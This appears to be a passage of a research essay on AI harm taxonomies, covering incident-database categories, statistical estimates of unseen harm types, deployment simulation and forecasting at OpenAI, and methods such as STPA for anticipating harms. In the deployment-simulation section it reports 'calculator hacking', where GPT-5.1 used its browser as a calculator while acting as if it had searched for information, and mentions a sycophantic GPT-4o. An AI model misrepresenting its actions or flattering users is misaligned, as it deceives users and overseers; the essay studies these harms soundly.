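The optimistic reading is therefore plausible for the seven domains, which are so broad that it is hard to think of a harm outside them. For anything more specific, the stable count is weak evidence, since the method would tend to produce it whether or not new kinds of harm were appearing. Slattery and colleagues expect new categories to emerge where their domains meet, for example when companies put language models into robots. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme designed for audits, makes the related criticism that the Repository maps risks without showing how to measure any of them.

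### Three categories that arrived late

The group behind the Repository also runs the AI Incident Tracker, whose categories have changed more. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's original ten categories were adapted from CSET's. It now has three more: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. *Harm Taxonomy* gives no reasons for the additions, but older lists show whether these harms were new.

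Shelby and colleagues listed emotional distress as a harm in 2023. The same year, Hoffmann and Frase discussed psychological harm in their explanation of CSET's taxonomy, giving the example of a child who sees a violent video and may be harmed whether or not she cries, but they deferred adding it to their codes until a later edition. When the AIAAIC volunteers compared nine taxonomies, they marked CSET's as lacking psychological harm. A harm that appears only in a taxonomy's explanatory text is easy to mistake for one that nobody has considered.

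Epistemic harm, which broadly means damage to people's ability to know what is true, also has older equivalents. Hoffmann and Frase mention "loss of trust or belief", and Shelby and colleagues have a sub-type for information harms. The Repository has had a subdomain for the loss of a shared sense of reality since its first 100 risks.

The sexual exploitation of children is much older than AI, but image generators have given offenders a new way to commit it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mentions child sexual abuse material as an example of "toxic content", in a subdomain about what AI systems expose their users to. That heading draws attention to the person who sees an image, but a child whose photograph someone turns into an abusive image with AI is a victim even if no unsuspecting user sees it. A separate category for child sexual exploitation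 makes it easier to count these children.

The tracker's three new categories cover harms that were already known but that its original list had left out or not listed separately. The Repository's maintainers added 948 risks but only one subdomain. In both projects, the number of categories depends heavily on what the maintainers choose to separate, so it is a poor measure of how many kinds of harm remain unknown.

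The additions change what researchers can count. A language model now rates each incident in the AI Incident Database for psychological harm, using submitted reports. But rating incidents one at a time still misses slow harms, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

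## Estimating what the taxonomies leave out

Researchers can look for gaps in a taxonomy by taking harms that its compilers did not use and trying to sort them into its categories. The share that fits no category helps researchers estimate how much they would find by looking further.

Li and colleagues did this with their 499 incidents involving generative AI. They began by combining two taxonomies, one by the AIAAIC volunteers and one on generative AI by Weidinger and colleagues. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They recorded up to two harms per incident, choosing the most severe if there were more. If a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for example, they coded the incident as if the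 decision had been a mistake.

They found one harm missing from the literature they had reviewed. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI output floods a space intended for human work. Several magazines, for instance, received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online portals.

A harm can be missing from a taxonomy and still be fairly common. Overburdening accounts for 26 of the 802 harms that the team coded. It is the ninth most frequent of the 48 types in their chart (41 according to the text), ahead of defamation.

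The size of the gap depends on what counts as new. If overburdening is the only new type, the older lists covered about 97% of the coded harms. Li and colleagues marked four other types that they had heavily altered or created, including copyright loss and the erosion of due process. Counting all five as gaps lowers coverage to 85%. But they describe overburdening as closely related to older categories about human creativity, so a coder who preferred broad categories could have put it there and reported 100% coverage.

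### When every incident fits

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats into nine domains, such as misuse, bias and unreliable outputs, which mostly describe causes of harm. Huwyler tried the taxonomy on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and reported that all of them fitted.

A taxonomy that fits every incident in a sample may still miss others. If a share *p* of all incidents would fit nowhere, the chance that *n* random ones all fit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for saturation. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 133 incidents, the 95% upper bound on the misfit rate is therefore 3/133, or about 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, all 133 would fit less than 5% of the time.

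Many tests of taxonomies have been smaller. Li and colleagues list tests on 41 incidents for the taxonomy by Pittaras and McGregor and about 100 for the one by Hoffmann and Frase. Even if every incident had fit, the upper bounds on the share of incidents left out would have been about 7% and 3%.

Huwyler's test was also easy to pass. Misuse accounted for 81 of the incidents and unreliable outputs for another 36, together 88% of the total, and the misuse domain is broad enough to include both deepfakes and staff using AI tools without approval. Huwyler gives no results for the taxonomy's 53 narrower sub-threats, and had already used the AI Incident Database to help decide which of them to prioritise. It is unclear which incidents the test included. In the results section, they date from May to November 2025 and misuse is the most common, but in the methods section, they date from 2019 to 2025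 and unreliable outputs and biases are the most common.

Perfect coverage can also hide misfits if coders must choose one of the listed categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort risks into the MIT scheme and into an older taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which has no domain for technical failures. Risks with no clear place in the older taxonomy all went under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62% of the total, compared with 44% for the nearest MIT domain. Such a gap shows up as a misfit only if coders can answer "none of these".

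### Harms that lists mention but neglect

The main purpose of the study by Rao and colleagues was to compare what different groups emphasise. They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections just repeated the site's template. The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates. Rao and colleagues compared these with 967 risks from the MIT Repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, using the seven MIT domains. These are the results for five of them:

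| Domain | Model cards | MIT Repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other mentions concerned discrimination and toxicity (44%) or technical failures (37%). These domains accounted for 27% and 24% of incidents.

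Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. For developers, the gap in malicious use is large enough to take seriously. But every domain appears in all three sources, so the comparison measures how much emphasis each domain gets, not whether it is covered. The sources also differ in ways that affect the percentages. Most of the models on Hugging Face are language models, whose developers have less reason to write about fake videos, and incident databases tend to miss slow harms. Rao and colleagues themselves defend researchers' attention to socioeconomic harms as forward-looking.

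Their examples show a more practical problem. One model card for a video generator lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". This arguably covers a scam in the AI Incident Database, in which deepfake videos cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars, but it would not have helped anyone prevent the scam.

### Estimating how many types remain unseen

Ecologists have long faced a similar problem in estimating how many species their surveys missed. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes the naturalist Corbet, who had trapped 118 species only once each and another 74 twice. He had clearly not found every species, and the number he had caught only once was a good clue to how many remained, because he had nearly missed those too.

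The Good-Turing estimate quantifies this clue. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the share of items in a sample whose type appears exactly once. When one item is set aside at random, its type is missing from the rest only if that type appears once in the whole sample. The share of such items therefore estimates the chance that the next item will be of a new type.

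In the data from Li and colleagues, 12 types of harm occur only once, among them job loss, self-harm and addiction. Dividing 12 by the 499 incidents gives 2.4%, so researchers who coded another hundred similar incidents could expect to find about two new types. Many incidents have two harms, so the chance that the next harm is of a new type is found by dividing by the 802 coded harms instead, which gives 1.5%.

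A second estimate, Chao1, concerns the total number of types. If many types occur once and few occur twice, there are probably many that do not occur at all. With *S* types in the sample, of which *f₁* occur once and *f₂* occur twice, the estimate is:

*S* + *f₁*² / (2*f₂*)

Li and colleagues have 48 types, with 12 occurring once (*f₁*) and 3 occurring twice (*f₂*), so the estimate is 48 + 144/6 = 72. A version that corrects for small counts replaces the second term with *f₁*(*f₁* − 1) / (2(*f₂* + 1)) and gives 64.5. Both estimate a lower bound, because many more types could exist that are too rare to affect the counts.

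The two methods give compatible results. Nearly every new incident would involve a type of harm already in the sample, even though the sample would still be missing at least a quarter of the types.

A taxonomy may include types of harm that are missing from the sample. Li and colleagues' full codebook contains harms they never used, and only one of the 48 types they used was absent from the earlier literature. Many of the 16 to 24 unseen types are therefore probably on some list already. The estimates measure how much a collection of incidents leaves out, so they are only an indirect guide to the gaps in a taxonomy.

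### Why these estimates are unreliable

The formulas treat incidents as independent random draws from one population, but similar incidents often occur in clusters. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes three months of additions to the AI Incident Database, including scam networks using paid advertisements and criminals using live deepfakes. Ten scams that follow the same script provide less evidence than ten unrelated events. If Huwyler's 133 incidents provided only as much evidence as 40 independent ones, the upper bound on misfits would rise from 2.3% to 7.5%.

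Someone also has to decide which reports describe the same incident. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped news reports by incident in their *RiskNet* dataset and found that a large incident can attract 40 or more reports. An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents could record a harm that happened once as happening 40 times, which would make the Good-Turing estimate too low.

Incident databases also depend on what people notice and choose to report. Suppose, for illustration, that journalists cover half of all incidents, and that 2% of the covered incidents and 10% of the rest fit no category. The overall misfit rate would be 6%, but researchers relying on press reports would estimate it at 2%, however many reports they read. The rule of three therefore bounds the misfit rate only for the kinds of incidents that people report.

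How finely the categories are divided matters even more. Li and colleagues recorded over-reliance once and addiction once. The MIT scheme would put both under "Overreliance and unsafe use". If the two cases came from different incidents, merging them would leave 47 types, with 10 occurring once and 4 occurring twice, and Chao1 would fall from 72 to 59.5. Slides by Li and Bickersteth (2025), *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, show the same counts plus one case of an additional type, "societal destabilization", which would raise the estimate from 72 to about 77. The estimate is too sensitive to single labels to establish how many kinds of harm exist.

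The rule that limits each incident to two harms also distorts the counts. A mild harm that occurs alongside two severe ones goes unrecorded, and it may have been the only example of its type.

Finally, the population can change as new technology creates harms that did not exist when researchers drew their sample. Corbet's estimate concerned species that already lived where he was trapping. Before people could generate a story in seconds, magazines had little reason to fear large numbers of machine-written submissions, so even a perfect sample of earlier incidents would not have included this harm. Good-Turing can estimate the chance that the next incident from the same population will be of a new type, but it cannot do this for incidents caused by next year's products.

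### Sampling a system's own output

A company can avoid some of these problems by drawing a random sample from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wanted to know whether their list of 20 categories of misbehaviour left out any common type. Before looking at the data, they published a method for calculating how common an unlisted type could be without their noticing it.

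They sampled about 700,000 of the model's responses and used an automated audit to search them for new types. They assumed that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times, and that no more than ten unknown types existed. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of responses should appear about 20 times in the sample. It has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the chance that any of ten such types does is at most 5%.

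The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any one unlisted type occurred in fewer than about one in 35,000 responses. That bound is almost 800 times tighter than the one from Huwyler's 133 incidents.

The weakest assumption is that the audit catches everything that appears ten times. The evidence for it is one earlier case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release, but they acknowledge that the behaviour was relatively common, so catching it is only limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Their sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

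Even a perfect audit of responses would cover only some of the harms a taxonomy is meant to list. A user who slowly gives up her friends for a chatbot may never receive a response that looks wrong on its own. A type of misbehaviour just below the threshold could also occur about 280 times in ten million responses.

### Forecasting behaviour that is already on the list

Companies can also estimate how often a behaviour they already worry about will occur once many more people use a model. A small test can easily miss a rare failure. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of a thousand queries would almost certainly find none, but a million queries would have a 63% chance of producing them at least once.

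Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from small tests:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a particular dangerous chemical.
2. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's response shows the behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model refuses almost every time.
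3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* queries, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The method uses a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events: the highest values in many distributions follow a predictable pattern. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model may fail after release even if it passed a small test.

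The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, only more of them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show what can go wrong if the test lacks a rare kind of query. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. A better formula may not help, because a model's responses to common queries may carry little information about its responses to unusual ones. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial test settings.

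More accurate forecasts of this kind would still not reveal gaps in a taxonomy, because the forecaster must first choose which behaviour to forecast. Nobody could have estimated the probability of calculator hacking before someone had thought of it or seen it.

A behaviour can be hard to forecast even after it has been named. Williams and colleagues used a different method. They had the new model answer messages from earlier real conversations, and from its answers they predicted that calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2. For emotional reliance, by then one of the listed categories, they predicted that the rate would fall slightly, from the previous model's 12.6 per 100,000 to 10.6, but it rose to 32.1.

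## The arguments over whether harms can be listed in advance

Before OpenAI could forecast how often emotional reliance would occur, someone had to think of it and put it on a list. Sceptics doubt that any list could include every harm of this kind. Their case has four premises:

1. Whether a system harms anyone depends on the context in which people use it.
2. General-purpose systems have an open-ended range of uses.
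3. People disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change.
4. People who work from a list pay less attention to harms that are not on it.

The sceptics conclude that nobody can list all harms in advance, and that relying on an incomplete list makes the harms it leaves out harder to notice.

### Context and open-ended uses

The harms that people expect from a system vary with its setting and the type of error it makes. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, collected 4,113 descriptions of possible harms from software in five imagined settings. In hiring and lending, the descriptions mainly concerned lost opportunities and resources. Legal trouble and damaged reputations were more common where the software looked for toxic language in online posts or staff emails. Missing toxic language led to more descriptions of representational harm, while flagging innocent messages led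 to more of allocative harm.

But a new context may change which harms occur without creating new kinds of harm. Buçinca and colleagues sorted the descriptions from all five settings into seven categories and a residual one, and the mix of categories differed between settings. This supports the objection only modestly, because they derived the categories from the same descriptions. Still, it shows that a short list of broad categories can be compatible with harms that depend strongly on context.

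Harms are harder to list when a system has open-ended uses. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked 42 Google employees to think of harms that various language-model applications might cause. The difficulty participants mentioned most often was imagining how people would use the application. One application detected toxic text, and the suggestion that a human resources department might use it to screen job applicants usually surprised participants. Some then pictured the department checking applicants' social media posts, while another could only imagine it checking cover letters. Deliberate misuse is at least as hard to foresee. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers neglect it because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour.

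However, software with unlimited uses can still have a limited number of kinds of harm. People use knives in countless ways, and doctors can still classify the wounds. An applicant whom the toxicity detector unfairly rejects loses an opportunity, whether the software read her letter or her posts. But knowing the broad categories of harm doesn't help a tester, who won't try the software on job applications unless she has thought that a human resources department might use it. The first two premises therefore make a strong case against a complete list of pathways to harm, but a weak one against a complete list of broad harms.

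### Disputed harms and misplaced attention

Participants in the *Farsight* study also disagreed about what counts as harm. One suggested harm of a maths tutor application was that students who did not use it might feel left behind. Some participants thought this crucial, while others objected to counting harms to people who don't have the product. Expert researchers also disagreed when they rated how likely and how severe the harms in the study were. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, and the average was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

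People can make a list despite most of this disagreement. The compiler can include the left-behind students and note that some people reject the complaint. Raters who disagree about severity can also work from the same list, although they will struggle to decide what to tackle first. Changes in people's views are harder to accommodate, because a compiler can't include a complaint that nobody has thought of yet.

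The fourth premise draws on Bowker and Star, who argue that anyone who creates a category unavoidably gives weight to some points of view and silences others. For example, the brainstorming tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts a language model to suggest one specific risk and tag it with one of six categories, none of which is "other". The model may still suggest an unusual risk, but the tag will make it look like a familiar one. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* warns of a related problem, "normalisation", in which putting an event in a standard category makes it seem less important than it was to the people it hurt.

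People without a list have blind spots too. Before the main *Farsight* study, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts. In the main study, most participants who worked unaided started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Fourteen participants then used a guide that combined a Microsoft method with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Many of them called the taxonomy a "mental checklist", and some began to think more about under-represented groups. But when the fourteen worked unaided again, they listed about as many harms as before. This result doesn't support the fear that a list narrows people's attention or the hope that it greatly widens it.

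*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams completed one of three impact assessment forms for an imagined video chatbot. It concludes that such forms can help people imagine harms.

If lists do distract people, then an incomplete list has a drawback, which compilers would have to weigh against the drawbacks of working without a list. The distraction would not show that a complete list is impossible.

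### Old interests and new pathways

People who think harms can be listed in advance argue that human interests are few and change slowly. People have always been able to lose their lives, health, money, freedom, reputation and friends, and new technology mostly creates new ways of losing them. So a list of these interests could be complete even if a list of the ways to harm them never is. The AIAAIC volunteers rely partly on this reasoning. They consulted human rights charters, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and classify harms rather than causes so that their categories do not depend on any particular technology.

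The argument holds up well against harms that seem new, because they take away things that people valued long before chatbots existed. When magazines received so many machine-written stories that they closed their submission portals, editors lost time and writers lost a place to publish. Users who grieved for GPT-4o lost a source of comfort. When someone puts a woman's face into a sexual deepfake, she loses privacy and dignity.

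However, people continue to claim new rights. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) affirms children's right to disengage from technology and to develop free from its addictive effects. The 1948 declaration doesn't mention such a right. An optimist can derive it from children's long-recognized interest in health, but only because that interest is broad enough to support very many rights.

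A category can also keep its name while its contents change. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) uses categories much like those of Shelby and colleagues and adds "legal harms", for text that is illegal to generate or own in some jurisdictions. Which texts belong in that category depends on the country and can change when legislators pass a new law.

The optimists are therefore probably right that broad categories of interest can be listed in advance. To prevent harm, developers also need to know the pathways that lead to it, and safety engineers have methods for finding them.

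### Working backwards from losses

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, as Buçinca and colleagues describe it, developers list the ways a system could fail and then consider the effects, causes and remedies. Because the method begins with failures, it can miss harm from a system that works as intended.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. It treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even though every component works, because someone or something gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances. The analysis has four steps:

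1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning conditions of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
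4. For each hazardous case, work out why it might happen and how to prevent it.

If analysts had applied STPA to Chicago's gunshot detectors before the police began using them, they might have listed two losses: people come to harm because the police arrive late, and officers injure or detain residents without good reason. One hazard would be an urgent emergency call that waits because no officers are free. Another would be officers approaching people they wrongly believe have fired a gun.

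The control structure would show alerts from the microphones going to dispatchers, who also receive emergency calls and send officers to both. Officers report back on what they find and when they are free again, and commanders set the rules on which jobs come first. The analysts could then examine the command "go to this alert":

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher does not give it | Someone has been shot and nobody has phoned for help |
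| The dispatcher gives it | The last free officers go to an alert while a violent break-in is under way elsewhere |
| The dispatcher gives it at the wrong time | Officers arrive after the gunman has left and stop people who had nothing to do with the shooting |
| Officers follow it for too long | They keep searching for bullet casings while emergency calls are waiting |

In the last step, the analysts would ask why a dispatcher might send the last free officers to an alert. Perhaps the commanders' rules give every alert top priority, or the dispatcher's screen doesn't show how many callers are waiting. The commanders could then require dispatchers to keep some officers in reserve.

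This analysis would have directed attention to the delays Hoffmann described, but only if the analysts had drawn the dispatchers and emergency calls as well as the microphones.

STPA's claim to thoroughness rests mainly on the third step. A dispatcher either gives a command or withholds it, and if giving it is unsafe, the problem lies in the command itself, its timing or its duration. The questions are exhaustive in the same way as TASRA's, but they only cover commands in the diagram. Analysts also still have to think of the circumstances, such as the case of the last free officers, when they answer "When would it be hazardous to give this command?"

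The analysis also depends on the losses chosen at the start. If nobody lists loss of privacy, the analysts will not discover that some residents object to living under microphones. If it is listed, every hour of listening becomes a hazard that no dispatch rule could remove, and the city would have to consider not installing the microphones.

STPA is also harder to apply where nobody gives commands. In Critch and Russell's story about the stress-advice chatbot, groups of friends received the same advice and encouraged one another to follow it. A diagram of one user and one chatbot would leave out that encouragement. An analyst could add the friends, but only after realising that they mattered. STPA makes the search for harms more systematic, but people still have to imagine the losses, the participants and the circumstances.

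### Tools that suggest harms

Several research groups have built tools to help people imagine harms. In one of them, AHA!, the user describes a system and chooses types of error to consider, such as wrongly rejecting someone. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then generates a list of people the system might affect. For each combination of person and error type, the tool creates a short scenario that ends with "you may be harmed because", and crowd workers and GPT-3 complete the sentence.

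Only 7% of the 4,113 responses were nonsensical or did not describe a harm. Crowd workers and GPT-3 produced similar numbers of distinct harms. In the hiring scenario, they averaged 11.1 and 10.9 types for each affected group, and the average rose to 13.6 when Buçinca and colleagues combined the two sources. They conclude that using both gives more diverse results. However, the combined set had six responses for each scenario instead of three, and a larger set will usually contain more types. A fairer comparison would have used six responses from crowd workers alone. Better evidence that the sources complement each other is that GPT-3 produced more harms to well-being, while crowd workers produced more legal and reputational ones.

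Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine professionals, who brainstormed harms themselves before seeing the tool's suggestions. All nine found plausible harms among the suggestions that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten about the stress on human content moderators. Some worried that the tool would replace the problem of thinking of harms with that of reading hundreds of them, and that teams might copy the suggestions into an impact assessment without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend the tool mainly as a second check, after people have brainstormed harms themselves.

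AHA! focuses on a system's errors, so it is poorly suited to finding harms from intended or malicious use. It might well have missed the damage done by Starbucks's scheduling software, which worked as planned. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) also complain in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* that the AHA! paper explains little about how the tool works internally. They built their own system for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

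Farsight works while someone is writing a prompt for a language model. It retrieves news about similar applications from the AI Incident Database, and a language model suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. Participants in the study first listed harms of an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids to examine the toxicity detector, and finally listed harms of an article summariser without help. Each aid had 14 users:

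| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.4 |
| A simpler version of Farsight | +3.0 |
| The guide with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues | −0.1 |

Farsight's users therefore learned something they could apply to a similar task, at least within the same session. More of them also considered people who don't use the product and harms that lead to further harms. Raters' average scores for the likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that quality stayed the same. But the raters agreed so little that the study could easily have missed a change in quality.

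Rao and colleagues describe RiskRAG, which helps developers anticipate the risks of a particular model. It draws on other models' documentation and the AI Incident Database, and incorporates ExploreGen, a tool in which a language model suggests possible uses. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a similar tool, BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles. Retrieval is a good way to tell developers about harms that others have encountered, but it can't find a harm that nobody has recorded.

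In both the AHA! study and the Farsight study, people judged whether the tool's suggestions seemed sensible, likely or severe, but neither study compared the suggestions with harms that occurred later. A stronger test would be to store a tool's suggestions before a product's release, wait a year or two, and then count how many of the actual harms were on the list and how many of the suggested harms had not occurred. Researchers would need both counts, because a tool could match almost every harm by producing thousands of vague suggestions. Testing the tools on older products would be quicker, but a recent language model's training data may already describe the resulting harms.

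### The "fool's errand" exchange

*UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) states that "a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time is a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and both the technology and its uses change quickly. The Advisory Body preferred to start from vulnerable communities and shared resources, and to keep the risks under review.

The AIAAIC volunteers quoted this remark and replied that developing a clear taxonomy of harms was difficult but "worthwhile, indeed necessary". They argued that it would help citizens report violations, journalists and auditors investigate, and developers manage risks.

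The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The UN AI Advisory Body rejected only a list "for all time". Its interim report lists risks under six headings and calls on people to identify and classify risks. The AIAAIC volunteers expect to keep adding to their taxonomy. Their reply is a good defence of a maintained list, but it gives no reason to think a permanent one is possible. *Coming Up Short* (Mauro, 2024) argued that the interim report's approach to risk management needed more structure.

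The groups differ on where a list should start. The AIAAIC taxonomy starts with what happens to people, such as psychological or financial harm. The UN AI Advisory Body argues in its final report for starting with who is at risk and where, and for asking who should be accountable.

In a May 2024 survey for the final report, the organisers asked experts which people or groups AI might harm over the next 18 months and received 188 meaningful answers. The global South appeared in 46 of them and marginalised communities in 43. These groups are so large that a developer would not know what to check. But at least two experts mentioned people who treat AI as a companion, almost a year before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Asking who might be harmed can reveal a problem early, although the answers can be as vague as any category of harm.

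### Revisable and plural taxonomies

If no list can be permanent, one compromise is to revise it. The AIAAIC volunteers argue that a taxonomy of harms from new technology has to be flexible, although stability suits the classification of plants and animals. The UN AI Advisory Body revised its own list within nine months, reducing the six headings to four, moving "values and norms" under "politics and society", and adding loneliness and isolation as examples of threats to individuals' health and safety.

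The last change makes it easier to notice someone who has given up her friends for a chatbot. But revisions also make it harder to tell whether harms are becoming more common, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem in incident classification. Suppose a database records 40 cases of psychological harm one year and 30 the next, after its editors create a separate category for unhealthy attachment. The number may have fallen only because some cases are now counted in the new category.

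When a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases comes out, statisticians handle the same problem by coding the same deaths under both editions. The database's editors could likewise code the first year's cases under both definitions. If 30 of the 40 remained under psychological harm, the ratio of new to old would be 0.75, and a later count of 60 under the new definition would correspond to about 80 under the old one. This works only if the ratio stays the same. If attachment cases were growing faster than other psychological harms, which is a likely reason for creating the category, the converted figure would be too low.

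Recoding also takes a lot of labor. Developing the AIAAIC taxonomy took dozens of people hundreds of hours, and the volunteers doubt that they can sustain this. Language models could reduce the labor needed. When Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the risks in the MIT Repository into its seven domains, its labels matched those of the human coders 83% of the time. Some of the mismatches were reasonable, since the domains overlap, but an error rate near 17% could hide a modest trend. Neither people nor models can recode details that the original report left out.

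Editors can also use several taxonomies at once, keeping an old one unchanged to measure trends and using a new one to look for harms that the old one misses. The AI Incident Database hosts several, partly because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Each additional taxonomy means more work classifying incidents, however. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database, so none yet provides a full record over time.

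A compromise that takes less work is to keep the broad categories fixed and revise only the specific ones. The AIAAIC taxonomy could develop this way, since the volunteers expect most additions to be specific harms. Totals for the nine broad types would then remain comparable, as long as each newly named harm stayed under the broad type where editors had already been recording it. That could be difficult if editors had used different broad types for the same harm. For example, one editor might have recorded the flood of machine-written stories as damage to business operations, a financial harm, and another as information degradation, a societal one.

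## What makes a harm unanticipated and how such harms arise

Strictly, an unanticipated harm is one that the people responsible for a system had not identified before it occurred. But people also use the word for harms that a company's own researchers had written about, and even for some that followed a tester's complaint. A harm often gets its own category only after it has hurt people, and the company responsible may then call it unanticipated.

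### Five degrees of foresight

It helps to separate five cases:

- Unforeseeable: nobody could have predicted the harm from what people knew at the time.
- Overlooked: someone could have predicted it, but nobody did.
- Foreseen elsewhere: outsiders predicted it, but the developer did not.
- Listed but untested: the developer had identified the harm but did not check whether the system would cause it.
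- Overridden: the developer had a warning about this particular system and went ahead.

If a developer had listed a harm or been warned about it, the harm was not strictly unanticipated, although its scale may still have been a surprise.

A harm can move from one case to another over time. In 1908 nobody could have foreseen that car exhausts would spread lead through cities, because nobody was adding lead to petrol. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The harm was then foreseeable, since doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. By 1925 workers making the additive had died and public health experts were warning about exhaust fumes, but companies overrode the warnings and resumed selling it in 1926.

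It is hard to prove that a harm was unforeseeable or overlooked, because a single forgotten warning would refute the claim. In the literature they reviewed, Li and colleagues found nothing about machine-written submissions flooding magazines, but an editor may well have predicted it without publishing the prediction. Conversely, an old remark can look like a prediction once the harm has occurred. A fair test is whether someone could have acted on the warning. For example, a developer could check the claim that "this version praises whatever users tell it", but "AI may harm vulnerable people" is too vague to check.

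People within a company can also differ in what they foresee, as the OpenAI researchers who studied emotional reliance and the people who approved releases did. Whether "OpenAI" anticipated the harm therefore depends on which of these people the name refers to.

### Merton and Collingridge

The sociologist Robert Merton examined why people fail to foresee the results of their actions in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He pointed out that unanticipated consequences can be welcome, and he described five causes:

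- People lack the relevant knowledge.
- They make errors, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- They want the immediate result so much that they ignore further effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest".
- Their basic values require an action, so they do not consider where it will lead.
- They make a public prediction that changes how others behave, so that it no longer comes true.

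These causes help to explain the five degrees of foresight, though the two lists don't match one to one. Lack of knowledge can lead to an overlooked harm. A team makes an error of habit if it keeps using last year's tests after people have started using its product differently. If managers discount a tester's doubts because they want more users, the cause is closer to the immediacy of interest, and more knowledge might not have changed their decision.

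Collections of incidents also leave out harms that were predicted and prevented. When a developer drops a feature because someone predicted it would cause harm, there is no incident to report. These collections therefore make people seem worse at foreseeing harm than they are.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, was more pessimistic about prediction. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car, which people could easily have redesigned in 1908, when they could not predict its effects on air quality. Now they know the effects, but too much else depends on cars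 for them to be redesigned easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that people who benefit from a technology also have an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge's main remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, so that nobody has to rely on just one. The reason for valuing speed is simple. If a mistake does a steady amount of harm each day, the total is:

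harm per day × (days until someone notices + days until someone fixes it)

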